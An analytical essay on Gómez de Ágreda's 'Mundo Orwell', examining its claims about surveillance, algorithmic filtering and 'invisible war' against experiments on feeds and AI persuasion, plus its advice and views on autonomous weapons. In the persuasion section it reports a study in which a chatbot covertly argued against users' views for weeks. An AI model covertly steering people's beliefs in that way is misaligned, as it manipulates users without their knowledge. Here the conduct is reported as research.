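# "Mundo Orwell" by Ángel Gómez de Ágreda: argument, advice and reception

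## What is "Mundo Orwell", and who wrote it?

*Mundo Orwell* is a book-length essay in Spanish by Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a Spanish Air Force colonel who had worked in cyber defence. Ariel published it on 5 March 2019. Its subtitle, *manual de supervivencia para un mundo hiperconectado*, means "survival manual for a hyperconnected world". The book is about what happens to people's freedom when so much of life passes through phones and online platforms. It is 432 pages long, according to the publisher's English synopsis of Gómez de Ágreda's *Orwell World* (2019).

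Hyperconnection means that people, devices and services stay linked online nearly all the time, so daily life depends on the link. To show how far this has gone, Gómez de Ágreda (2019), in *I-ntentando e-xplicar lo que significa la ciberseguridad*, recalls a joke version of Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs that had circulated on social networks some years earlier. It put internet access at the very bottom, below food and shelter. He adds, half seriously, that the security of that access belongs lower still.

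Algorithmic filtering is the automatic selection and ordering of what a person sees online, based on data about that person. In the same article, Gómez de Ágreda gives the example of a holiday advert whose price rises as the user shows more interest, and whose offers vary with the user's location, standard of living, habits or beliefs. The pricing depends on the same data as the filtering but is a separate matter, since a company can charge people differently without hiding anything from them. He worries more about what never reaches the user's phone.

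Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose to change what people believe or do. Gómez de Ágreda uses the word more loosely. In *La guerra tecnológica es más que una distopía*, a February 2020 interview with Fundación Pablo VI about the book, he speaks of disinformation and then corrects himself to "shaping of reality". He also says that ordinary people who pass on false news play a part in it. Under the strict definition, someone who shares a false story in good faith is not spreading disinformation, even if sharing it helps whoever invented it.

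### The author

Gómez de Ágreda trained as a transport pilot and parachutist, but the posts relevant to the book were in teaching and cyber defence. He taught strategy and international relations at CESEDEN, the Spanish armed forces' centre for higher defence studies. He was head of cooperation at the Joint Cyber Defence Command, which protects the Spanish military's networks, and he represented Spain at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia.

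Gómez de Ágreda (2019) describes the origin of the Tallinn centre in *Tecnologías digitales y los riesgos de la cibernética en la seguridad nacional*. In 2007 attackers sent so many requests to Estonian websites, including those of banks, hospitals and transport services, that the sites stopped responding. The attack lasted more than two weeks. He traces it to Russia and thinks the Kremlin probably organised it, though he accepts that nobody has been able to prove this. Estonia then promoted the creation of the centre. An officer with that background would easily connect everyday web use with national defence, which probably explains why a book about phones and social networks discusses war so much.

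By the summer of 2019 he headed geopolitical analysis in the Ministry of Defence's defence policy secretariat. He had published around a hundred articles and book contributions, including two pieces in the magazine *Telos* in 2018, one on false news and the other on a military doctrine of winning by persuasion first and by combat only if necessary. He later served as defence attaché in South Korea and Japan, and Ariel's current biography lists him as a colonel in the reserve.

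Gómez de Ágreda completed his doctorate after the book came out, at the Technical University of Madrid, with a thesis on the ethics of AI, *Ética del ecosistema híbrido cognitivo entre el espacio físico y el ciberespacio* (2021). In it he studied more than a hundred codes of AI ethics and extracted their common principles. He argues that their drafters looked for principles suited to each technology and gave too little thought to the kind of society that using it produces. One chapter of the thesis deals with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision at that moment. Gómez de Ágreda (2020) had already objected, in *Ethics of autonomous weapons systems and its applicability to any AI systems*, that most AI ethics codes cover civilian uses and largely ignore military ones, although the same technology serves both.

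His more systematic work therefore came after *Mundo Orwell* and continued in the same direction. *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos* (Flores Vivar, Gómez-de-Ágreda and Gómez-López, 2023) starts from the observation that armed forces now fight much of a conflict away from any battlefield, and *Un mundo falaz* (2026) returns to manipulation and geopolitics. The 2019 book is an essay by an experienced officer with authority on cyberattacks and propaganda, but much less on teenagers' self-esteem or the future of employment, which he also discusses.

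### Editions

Ariel timed the first edition of *Mundo Orwell* (2019) to the 70th anniversary of George Orwell's novel *1984*, published in 1949. The audiobook followed on 11 June 2019. The reissue came out on 29 October 2025 to mark the 75th anniversary of Orwell's death.

It is unclear whether the reissue changed the text. Ariel announced it without mentioning a revision, added chapter or new prologue. Ariel did cut the sales copy to a few lines and drop the remark that readers need a survival manual. The new copy presents the book as a warning about where the world is heading and a plea to change course, but keeps the 2019 list of topics word for word. Ariel has also used this copy for an edition of *Mundo Orwell* dated March 2019, so it is not evidence that the text changed. If the text is the same, it predates ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

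### What the book takes from "1984"

Orwell wrote *1984* (1948) as an attack on the totalitarian states of his own time, but set it in a grim future. Its main character, Winston Smith, is a minor official in a London ruled by a single Party. A poster in the hallway of his building shows the enormous face, more than a metre wide, of Big Brother, the Party's leader, whom nobody seems to have met. The telescreen in Winston's flat broadcasts to him and also lets others watch him. He can turn it down but never fully off, and he cannot know when someone is looking. The Thought Police hunt for disloyal opinions. Winston's job is to rewrite the past to match whatever the Party now says happened.

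In its summary, Ariel promises only "part of the spirit" of all this. In *Mundo Orwell*, a review of the book for a Chilean military studies journal, Canepa Brandt (2025) likewise says that Gómez de Ágreda uses the novel's ideas as a starting point. His two 2019 articles suggest how he uses them. In the article on national security, he writes that Orwell's state put a camera in every room, whereas people in 2019 each carry two good cameras everywhere and keep the battery charged. In the cybersecurity article, he describes Big Brother as a database that records how people type, move the mouse and walk, and where they go and when. He says the resulting profile is more accurate than the picture they have of themselves.

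Gómez de Ágreda argues that platforms show each user a tailored reality, and that when the physical world contradicts the screen, people doubt their own eyes before they doubt Google. This is very close to the novel, where the Party's last and most essential command is to reject the evidence of one's eyes and ears. But Winston's ministry rewrites the facts into one version for everybody and destroys the others, while a filter gives every user a different selection and destroys nothing. Gómez de Ágreda's own history of the press also shows this difference. He says the American newspaper owners Pulitzer and Hearst slanted the news but at least gave their readers a coherent story, whereas people now get a stream of disconnected items in "a world without narratives". Orwell's Party, by contrast, enforces a single narrative. The title "Orwell World" therefore describes surveillance well enough,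 but it fits the way people now get their information much more loosely.

Loneliness is a less obvious link between the book and *1984*. The *Nota introductoria* to a discussion of the novel in a journal of Mexico's national university reads it through the philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom totalitarian rule depends on isolating people and breaking their ties with one another. Gómez de Ágreda describes something similar happening without police. He writes that among some four billion internet users, anyone can find a person who shares a given idea, however absurd, and can look elsewhere for company on the next one. People no longer have to come to terms with their neighbours or accept every side of another person. He grants that this has ended the isolation of people with unusual interests, but thinks it has also led to selfishness and radicalisation.

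The main difference from Orwell's novel is why people submit. In the novel, a party-state coerces citizens with the threat of prison and torture, while users of online platforms mostly hand over their data because it is convenient. Gómez de Ágreda makes this central to his argument and calls it "the trap of comfort". Political thinkers have long described a trade between liberty and security, but he thinks people have now given up both for quick, apparently free services that they had not missed a few months earlier. He gives two small examples: the "ten-year challenge", in which people posted a current photograph beside one from a decade before, and FaceApp, an application that makes a face look older.

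The contrast is inexact on both sides. Orwell's telescreens are mainly for Party members. Most of the "proles", the working majority, have none at home, and the Party keeps them quiet with lotteries, films and cheap novels, which is much closer to the world of FaceApp than the Thought Police are. Convenience is also not quite the same as free consent. Gómez de Ágreda compares dependence on the phone with dependence on tobacco, alcohol or drugs. He also mentions an online service whose terms of use made customers sign away their immortal souls, partly as a joke and partly to prove that nobody reads such documents. The journalist Marta Peirano, whom he cites, told the Spanish magazine La Marea that platforms work hard to make their surveillance look banal, and that users put up with it partly because they are addicted to the service. If she is right, users choose less freely than the word "choosing"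 suggests. Still, nobody arrests people for leaving their phones at home, and practical advice makes sense only where people have that kind of freedom, which Orwell's Winston Smith lacks.

### How the book is laid out

Canepa Brandt gives the fullest account of how the book is organized, but he leaves out the chapter titles and skips chapter three. He also mixes in his own remarks, such as comments on drones in the current war between Russia and Ukraine, which can hardly come from a book published in 2019.

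Gómez de Ágreda says he opens with the speed of technological change. Technology used to advance at a fairly steady pace and now changes so fast that whole communities risk falling behind, while everyone else grows more dependent on devices and digital services. The first two chapters, on digital life, cover the move of conversation onto social networks, the anxiety that comes from constant comparison and the search for approval, and the effect of digital leisure on children's and young people's sense of time and reality. They also introduce disinformation, as one of the main tools for destabilising a society, and covert marketing, in which companies use personal data to aim persuasive messages at individuals who may not recognise them as advertising.

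The middle chapters, four and five, cover security, liberty and war. Gómez de Ágreda argues that states are undermining basic rights by building systems of control in the name of security. This matters for the comparison with *1984* because discussion of comfort and convenience tends to focus on companies rather than the state. He then turns to cyberattacks, which range from the sabotage of essential infrastructure to the theft of sensitive information. They allow small states, and even loose groups such as the hacker collective Anonymous, to challenge great powers. Finally, he discusses AI in military planning, including autonomous drones and systems that predict behaviour, and the danger of leaving critical decisions to machines.

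The book returns to disinformation here, as a weapon between states. Canepa Brandt singles out the example of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and its "alternative facts". The phrase dates from January 2017, after the election, when Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway used it on television. The error may be the reviewer's or the author's. The example also fits oddly in a discussion of rival states, since it concerns a candidate misleading his own country.

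The last chapters are about education, ethics and AI. Gómez de Ágreda wants schools to teach ethical values and critical thinking. He asks for clear limits on what people allow machines to do, and warns that only the rich may be able to afford some of AI's improvements. According to Canepa Brandt, he ends hopefully, presenting well-managed technology as a means to a fairer world. Ariel's Spanish summary also lists "the end of work as we knew it" among the main themes, next to manipulation, hidden truth, privacy and threats to freedom, but the topic has no obvious place in this outline and the reviewer says almost nothing about it.

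The publisher, Ariel, says the book is neither for nor against technology. According to the English synopsis, "being a technophobe or a technophile is useless" because the future has arrived whether people want it or not, and readers need the intellectual tools to survive in it and, if possible, get the most out of it. The synopsis is still alarming in tone, with references to cases that cause goose bumps and "a war of all against all".

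Gómez de Ágreda's articles of the same year also express mixed views of technology. In the one on cybersecurity, he warns against dramatising, calls the internet an environment that amplifies the good and bad in people, and credits it with making the sequencing of the human genome possible. In the one on national security, he calls the technologies that people have embraced "particularly harmful". He assumes they are here to stay, and the publisher describes him fairly on that point. But he is much closer to a critic than an impartial judge of what they have done to people so far.

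## How does the book say that data and algorithms reduce people's freedom, and is it right?

Gómez de Ágreda argues that a chain of causes starts with the speed of technological change and ends with people who no longer really choose what they think. The review by Canepa Brandt takes the start of this chain, and the part about governments, from the book itself. The middle is clearest in the author's two 2019 articles and in his interview with Fundación Pablo VI about the book. Put in order, the steps are:

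1. Technology changes faster than people and societies can adapt to it.
2. People come to depend on devices and digital services, which change how they work, shop and deal with one another.
3. In return for these services, people give away their data. Gómez de Ágreda regards the data as part of the person. In the interview he calls them an integral part of "our digital self", and in the article on national security he compares them to flesh and bone.
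4. Platforms use the data to choose what each person sees. They stand between the user and a huge mass of information and offer an easy, pleasant way through it.
5. People then see the world through that filter, so it shapes what they believe and therefore what they choose.
6. States, meanwhile, build systems of control in the name of security, and these erode basic rights.

Few readers will dispute the first two steps, although they are vague. The third depends heavily on the metaphor of data as flesh and bone, which implies that giving data away is a loss in itself. But someone who hands over a location history still has everything they had before. The difference is that other people can now use a copy of it, so the harm has to come from the later steps.

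Gómez de Ágreda also makes a shorter argument that doesn't depend on a filter. In the cybersecurity article he compares the loss of privacy to moving from a big city to a village of a few dozen people. The more others know about someone, the less room that person has to depart from the norm. A person whose whole life is known ends up like a toy slot car, able to move only along its lane. The village comparison is good but incomplete. Villagers conform because their neighbours can shun them, which a database can't do. Being known restricts people when somebody with power over them, such as an employer, an insurer or the police, can use the knowledge.

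### Security against liberty

In the "trap of comfort", people give up their liberty without being forced, whereas in the book's middle chapters, as Canepa Brandt reports them, the state restricts liberty and offers security in return, which is the older and more familiar bargain. The two accounts blame different people, but they are compatible. In the cybersecurity article, Gómez de Ágreda points out that the data a phone collects are often available both to the company and to the states with jurisdiction over its infrastructure. A government can therefore benefit from surveillance through devices that its citizens chose to buy.

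Gómez de Ágreda is not consistently wary of the state, though. In the article on national security, he says that controlling physical borders is no longer enough for sovereignty, because resources now move through cyberspace and the "cognitive" sphere, meaning what people perceive and think. He wants the state to be able to exercise its authority there too. An officer responsible for defending a country against propaganda would naturally want this, but a government with authority over the cognitive sphere could also use it to manage its own citizens' opinions, which is very close to what the book warns about. He doesn't explain how to distinguish protecting citizens from controlling them.

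### Why he calls it a war

Gómez de Ágreda uses the term "invisible war" for the continuous struggle over people's beliefs and will, fought without open violence. He told Fundación Pablo VI that war is a clash of wills, and that altering someone's will can therefore count as an act of war. Citizens are victims of this war because others are changing their view of the world, weapons when they pass on false stories, and the battlefield because the fight is over what they feel and believe.

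In the article on national security, Gómez de Ágreda places this in a short history of war. Armies used to meet on open plains, then guerrillas and terrorists brought war into homes and streets, and now cyberspace takes it inside people. He puns in Spanish that these operations work through *afectos* (feelings) instead of *efectos* (physical effects).

In the cybersecurity article, Gómez de Ágreda acknowledges that the word usually means a confrontation between states, each trying to impose its will, that passes a certain threshold of violence. That threshold was traditionally measured in deaths or physical destruction. He declines to discuss whether digital attacks qualify, and says that their capacity to bend an adversary's will is what matters.

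His best reason for dropping the threshold is that an adversary can keep each attack too small to justify a response, while the attacks together weaken the country. A government that waits for violence before it reacts will miss this.

Still, the definition in the interview is far too broad. It requires no minimum level of violence and no state involvement. It hardly requires an enemy, since he says that everyone is an actor in this war to some degree. It therefore covers any case of one party changing another's will, including a supermarket advertisement, a candidate's leaflet, or a doctor talking a patient out of smoking. The inference is also faulty. Even if war is a clash of wills, other clashes of wills, such as lawsuits and strikes, are not wars. He adds that a continuous war becomes indistinguishable from peace, but then it is hard to see what would count as evidence that a country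 was not in one.

A better definition would have to specify what is wrong with the influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Gómez de Ágreda could use this distinction and reserve "war" for cases in which a hostile state or organised group secretly deceives a population to weaken it. That would exclude the doctor, the leaflet and most advertising, but still include foreign propaganda spread through fake accounts.

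It would also exclude much of what the book complains about. Companies that use covert marketing and addictive feeds want money and have no particular enemy. Some of this is manipulation and may well reduce people's autonomy, but calling it war mostly obscures who is doing it and why.

### Donald Trump and "alternative facts"

Canepa Brandt places the book's example of "alternative facts" in Trump's 2016 campaign, but the phrase dates from 22 January 2017, two days after Trump took office, when Kellyanne Conway used it to defend the White House press secretary's false claims about the size of the inauguration crowd. It spread quickly, and by 2 February a Spanish commentary reproduced in Watching America's *Not Yet 1984 But Close* (2017) had quoted it as Conway's and linked it to the new popularity of Orwell's novel.

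Canepa Brandt paraphrases the passage instead of quoting it. The slip is slightly more likely to be his than the book's, because he mixes his own remarks into the summary elsewhere, and because Gómez de Ágreda was writing about false news in 2018, when the episode was recent.

More importantly, the example doesn't illustrate the argument. Conway spoke on national television, and anyone could compare her words with photographs of the crowd. No platform had to profile anybody or hide anything. The episode does fit the book's worry that people will stop trusting their own eyes, but politicians were causing that distrust long before algorithms. Jesús Andreu, then director of the Spanish foundation Fundación Carolina, made a similar objection early in Trump's term, complaining in *'Alternative Facts' Are Born from Our Prejudices* that critics were treating ordinary lies as something new.

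Cambridge Analytica would have been a much better example from the same campaign. This British consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and worked for Trump in 2016. Gómez de Ágreda mentions the affair in the cybersecurity article, but only to regret that it made so little impression on the public. The case illustrates his chain from careless users to political messages based on their profiles, although there is no proof that the messages changed anyone's mind.

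### Do hidden messages and personal data change minds?

The same article calls the internet "a perfect machine for convincing" because it shows each person a selected part of reality and draws people into discussion, and they hold more firmly to conclusions they helped to reach. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested something close to both ideas. They compared four kinds of AI persuasion with a control group, and all four changed attitudes. But neither tailoring the message to the recipient nor letting people interact with the AI worked much better than sending everyone the same generic message. This raises a problem for Gómez de Ágreda's account, in which personal data give platforms their power.

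The most impressive evidence that machines can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

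The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were very bad at noticing which claims were false. These findings support Gómez de Ágreda's warnings about information overload rather than his argument about profiling. He describes "infoxication", a constant bombardment of information, and says that a shower of disinformation can counter almost any fact.

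Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

Somebody was also plainly arguing a case in these conversations, whereas the invisible war is supposed to be subtle and continuous. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came much closer to testing that. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a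 single openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The covert method may have failed partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and eight weeks is short compared with years of using a phone. Even so, the result is poor support for the idea that hidden influence is especially dangerous because nobody notices it. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the strong effects in studies have not appeared in the real world at all.

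### Do feeds change minds?

The best test of a filter that selects what people see, as opposed to a chatbot that argues with them, is a field experiment on the social network X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

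Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one changed some political opinions. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the other party did not change.

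Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm on X had led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts after it was switched off. This might also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, a result many people took as good news about algorithms. Gauthier and colleagues accept that the users who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may also have differed from the rest in ways the study could not measure.

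This supports the claim that filtering affects beliefs, though the effects are modest and come from one platform at one time. It also complicates the question of autonomy, because nobody forced these users to follow the accounts they saw and liked. If autonomy means forming beliefs without hidden steering, then theirs depends largely on whether they understood why they were shown those accounts, and probably few did.

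The experiment also contradicts Gómez de Ágreda's claim that if people like a colour, everything they see will turn into shades of it. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw to 9.3%, from 5.4% in a feed of accounts they had picked themselves. This made their feeds less one-sided, though the posts were still overwhelmingly from their own side.

### What people never see

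In 2019, Gómez de Ágreda had already made a good reply to the persuasion experiments. In the cybersecurity article, he says that people lose the capacity to choose when part of reality is hidden from them, as well as when they are lied to. A filter that keeps one side's arguments off the screen can limit people's choices without persuading them of anything. Studies that measure how well a message works cannot detect this.

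The data from X suggest that Gómez de Ágreda is right that algorithms hide information from users. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. Users who kept the default algorithmic feed would have had little reason to notice that more than half of the news posts were missing.

Whether people end up knowing less is a separate question. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking social media posts in a large field experiment, including one that added news to increase people's knowledge of it. Of ten main outcomes, the study found significant effects on polarisation, users' experience of the platform and the time they spent on it, but not on political knowledge. Perhaps people skip the news when a feed offers it, or get it elsewhere anyway.

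The reply also can't apply to every omission, because all newspaper editors and librarians leave things out. Gómez de Ágreda himself says that Hearst's papers helped bring about the war that ended Spanish rule in Cuba, and those papers gave every reader the same front page. Omission takes away someone's freedom only if it is hard to notice and hard to get around. Omissions are harder to notice in feeds than in newspapers, because no two users see the same feed and nobody can compare it with a printed copy. But they are not as hard to get around, at least on X in 2023, where users could switch to a chronological feed in another tab.

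So there is strong evidence that platforms choose what people see, moderate evidence that this choice can shift some opinions, and weak evidence that personal data make the influence much more powerful. None of these experiments shows people losing the capacity to choose. They also don't test the political step in the book's argument, since a state can use people's data to watch and punish them without changing their beliefs.

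## What does the book tell readers and governments to do?

### The survival manuals

Each chapter of *Mundo Orwell* ends with a short "survival manual" of practical advice. Canepa Brandt says the manuals cover social networks, disinformation, manipulation and privacy, but neither he nor the publisher lists the individual tips. Gómez de Ágreda's articles and talks from around the same time indicate his views on these subjects, though the manuals may contain different advice.

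Gómez de Ágreda mostly describes bad habits and leaves readers to infer the advice. On privacy, he calls FaceApp and the ten-year challenge "bait" in the cybersecurity article, because companies earn millions by pooling what people upload for fun. The lesson is presumably to ask what the owner of a free novelty gets out of it. Fundación Pablo VI's *Ángel Gómez de Ágreda*, an account of a February 2021 debate, reports his claim that the White House had to get rid of Joe Biden's exercise bike because it could expose confidential information about the president's health. He then asked why anyone should worry only about Biden's bike, when ordinary people's smartwatches and fitness bands reveal similar information.

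Gómez de Ágreda spoke to Fundación Pablo VI in 2020 about ordinary people's part in the invisible war. His remarks imply that readers should respond to disinformation and manipulation by checking stories before sharing them, objecting to false ones and putting up with some inconvenience.

For social networks, he recommends giving a coherent public account of oneself to avoid needing implausible excuses later. He argues that an ordinary user can hardly tell a different story to each audience, and that somebody will eventually see whatever is in the cloud. The recommendation is sensible for a politician or a colonel, but worse for someone with good reason to present themselves differently at work and among friends. It also fits badly with his later article for Telos, in which he values privacy because it leaves people room to depart from the standard.

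He gives companies the simpler advice to keep their software up to date. WannaCry, a program that locked computers' files and demanded a ransom, spread across the world in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Computers with the update were protected. Updates keep intruders out, but they do little about the book's main concern, because platforms get their data from users who have agreed to hand it over.

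Others have given more practical advice. At the 2021 debate, Mar Cabra, a journalist who worked on the Panama Papers investigation into offshore companies, suggested leaving the phone outside the bedroom, putting it in flight mode and not looking at it constantly. Arroyo Guardeño (2025), in *El alto precio de lo gratuito*, recommends installing only the applications and services people need. This is closer to Gómez de Ágreda's concern because it reduces the amount of data that leaves the phone, while Cabra's tips mainly protect sleep and attention.

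### What he asks of schools and governments

The last chapters turn to public policy. Canepa Brandt reports calls for lessons in ethics and critical thinking, limits on what machines may do, regulation of AI, protection of privacy, a solid ethical framework and cooperation between countries. These are general aims more than policies, and he mentions no particular law, regulator or penalty.

Gómez de Ágreda welcomes school technology that adapts lessons to each pupil, because it offers new opportunities to students from different backgrounds. But the software can adapt only by recording what each pupil does and gets wrong, which means building the kind of profile he objects to in advertising. Whether this is acceptable depends on who keeps the records and what else they may do with them, so his education policy depends on his privacy policy working first.

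In the cybersecurity article he asks for technical measures that make systems hard to break into, social norms of civil behaviour online, and laws that close any remaining gaps. He says people first need to understand how cyberspace has changed their lives and values. It isn't clear why understanding has to come first, since secure default settings protect even users who never open the settings menu.

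By February 2020 he was more doubtful about the collective remedies. He told Fundación Pablo VI that ethics codes often hide an unwillingness to legislate and become mere propaganda. He expected no global regulation soon, because every country wanted to extend its sovereignty into digital space and the internet was fragmenting. Europe was still the model for regulation, but he thought its capacity to act was very limited and that outside powers had cannibalised its industry. He said civil society could put pressure on states and companies only if the public became more aware of what data are worth.

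This is hard to reconcile with the book's hopeful ending, which relies heavily on an ethical framework and international cooperation. Perhaps Gómez de Ágreda would say that a framework is useful when laws follow it, but harmful as a substitute for them.

Gómez de Ágreda has been right about global rules so far, but he was probably too pessimistic about Europe. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Public concern may have contributed to these laws, but the EU could pass them without waiting for most citizens to learn the value of their data.

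Adriana Maldonado, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, said at the 2021 debate that rules for platforms are useless if users don't realise what downloading an application involves. She said the companies had a duty to inform them. The experiment on X partly supports her view, because switching off the algorithm didn't reverse its effect on people's opinions. A legal right to another feed may therefore do little for someone who has already used the default one for years.

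### Can an informed person resist alone?

It is odd to tell people to defend themselves by perceiving more clearly if platforms shape what they perceive. Gómez de Ágreda has made this problem worse over time. El Plural's *Ángel Gómez de Ágreda* (2026), an interview about his later book *Un mundo falaz*, quotes him as saying that three big technology companies have "absolute control over reality" and more power than states. Taken literally, this would make any survival manual pointless, though he presumably doesn't mean it that way. But even in 2019 he was writing that the structure of the internet favours large groups, companies and states over individuals, and that people cannot keep up with its changes.

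Gómez de Ágreda argues that individuals have to do their part but cannot succeed alone. In the cybersecurity article he complains that people are so used to leaving their security to the state or to others that they struggle to accept any responsibility for it. In the Telos article he says that people must first win their rights and then defend them constantly. He compares those who take their rights for granted to children who think yoghurts appear in the fridge by magic. He describes rights as resting on the strength of a group. Informed individuals therefore matter mostly because they can press for better rules together.

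But he also told Fundación Pablo VI that audiences have become too segmented to debate and have even lost a common language. A campaign for better rules needs debate and a common language, and he doesn't explain how to restore them. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, came closer to an answer at the 2021 debate, where she argued for rebuilding ties in the physical world, beginning with the family.

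Gómez de Ágreda's own experience suggests that knowing about a filter isn't enough to avoid being misled by it. When *Mundo Orwell* came out, he writes in the Telos article, his social networks filled with people praising it, and he felt ready to declare himself king of the world. Outside, people were reading the novelist Arturo Pérez-Reverte or playing Pokémon Go. He admits that the first reaction is to think the real world has a design fault. He had explained in the book's opening pages that the digital world puts each user at its centre, yet it took people outside his network to correct his impression.

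There is better evidence on whether training helps. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. They worked with a state government agency to give some of the children a four-month course on recognising misinformation, mainly about health. Those children became better at telling true claims from false ones and relied less on unreliable sources. The improvement was still there four months after the course and extended to political claims, which the course had not focused on. The children's parents also became better at telling true claims from false ones.

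Advance warnings have weaker effects. Psychologists call this approach inoculation, because it shows people a manipulative technique in a harmless form so that they recognise it later. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed 11,759 people across five experiments. Warnings in text or video could keep working for a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Reminders helped, apparently because people had been forgetting what they learned.

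These results support the book's proposal on schools more than they support a page of tips at the end of a chapter. The Bihar pupils were taught for months alongside classmates, in a programme backed by a government agency. Someone who reads the manual once is more like the participants who got a single warning and forgot it.

Both studies also deal with claims that people can see. Someone who has learned to spot a false headline is no better at noticing a true one that a platform left out. Neither experiment tested the natural defence against omission, which is to look elsewhere, for example by going directly to a newspaper or asking someone with a different feed.

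### New rights as an alternative

José María Lassalle, Spain's former secretary of state for the digital agenda, published *Ciberleviatán* with Arpa in May 2019, two months after *Mundo Orwell* came out. The title refers to *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century defence of an all-powerful sovereign. Lassalle's concern for liberty is similar to Gómez de Ágreda's, but he proposes new digital rights to protect it.

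The main advantage of this approach is that a right can protect people who have never read a survival manual. If the law forbids companies to use people's religion to target advertising, people don't have to notice the targeting to be protected from it. The weakness is enforcement. Spain's government, for example, presented a Charter of Digital Rights in July 2021, but it is not legally binding. The Comité de Bioética de España's *Informe CBE sobre el borrador de Carta de Derechos Digitales* devoted one of its two general reflections on the draft to the tendency to proclaim new rights in response to technology. In November 2025 Telos published an issue on the charter's guarantees and was still asking how to ensure that technology serves people and democracy.

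A charter without legal force is very close to the ethics codes that Gómez de Ágreda distrusts. Lassalle's approach therefore depends on people insisting on their rights, as *Mundo Orwell* asks readers to do. But his approach gives them something definite to insist on, which a general call for awareness does not.

### Autonomous weapons

Gómez de Ágreda's most specific policy view concerns autonomous weapons. He told Fundación Pablo VI in 2020 that armed forces already had more than 130 such systems in operation. He gave air defence against missiles as an example and said the systems were nothing like the robots in films. Nobody pilots them remotely, and engineers design them to keep working when the guidance signal is poor or when the user wants to avoid sending any signal.

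Manufacturers say that these weapons are more precise than soldiers and better at distinguishing targets, because machines don't get stressed or tired. Gómez de Ágreda replies that this assumes very advanced AI, and that even then a predetermined outcome destroys the dignity of the person killed. He thinks it is unethical to let software without feelings or empathy decide whether to kill. This objection applies to machines that attack people, but hardly to his own example, in which the target is a missile.

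Even so, he doesn't want a ban. He thinks limits on use are more realistic, because every weapon ever developed has ended up being used. He adds that the Second Lateran Council tried to prohibit crossbows in the twelfth century, "obviously" without result.

The crossbow is a bad example for his purpose, because the rule that failed was a limit on use, which is the kind he prefers. The council's canon of 1139 condemned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, but left people free to make them, own them and use them against non-Christians.

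Modern bans on weapons can restrain armies, but they work least well where governments expect a war. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the UN convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons, and such lasers have not become ordinary weapons. Gómez de Ágreda mentions the comparison with anti-personnel mines, which soldiers lay for a precise purpose and which explode years later with effects nobody wanted. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty that bans these mines, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.

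Governments can also combine a ban with limits. Ramalho, in *Towards broadening the perspective on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems' ethics and regulations*, prefers a position between total prohibition and no regulation. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limiting the rest. Gómez de Ágreda's argument from dignity fits this proposal better than his conclusion does.

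His case for limits is stronger on responsibility. He says whoever programs a weapon for a mission should answer for the consequences, including the unforeseen ones. Telos' *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025) describes a similar approach, which holds the commander who deploys the weapon responsible. It also raises the question of what happens when the weapon's speed and complexity exceed a human's ability to intervene. Blaming the commander afterwards doesn't prevent the mistake. Limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate would help, because a commander can judge these beforehand even if nobody can follow each shot.

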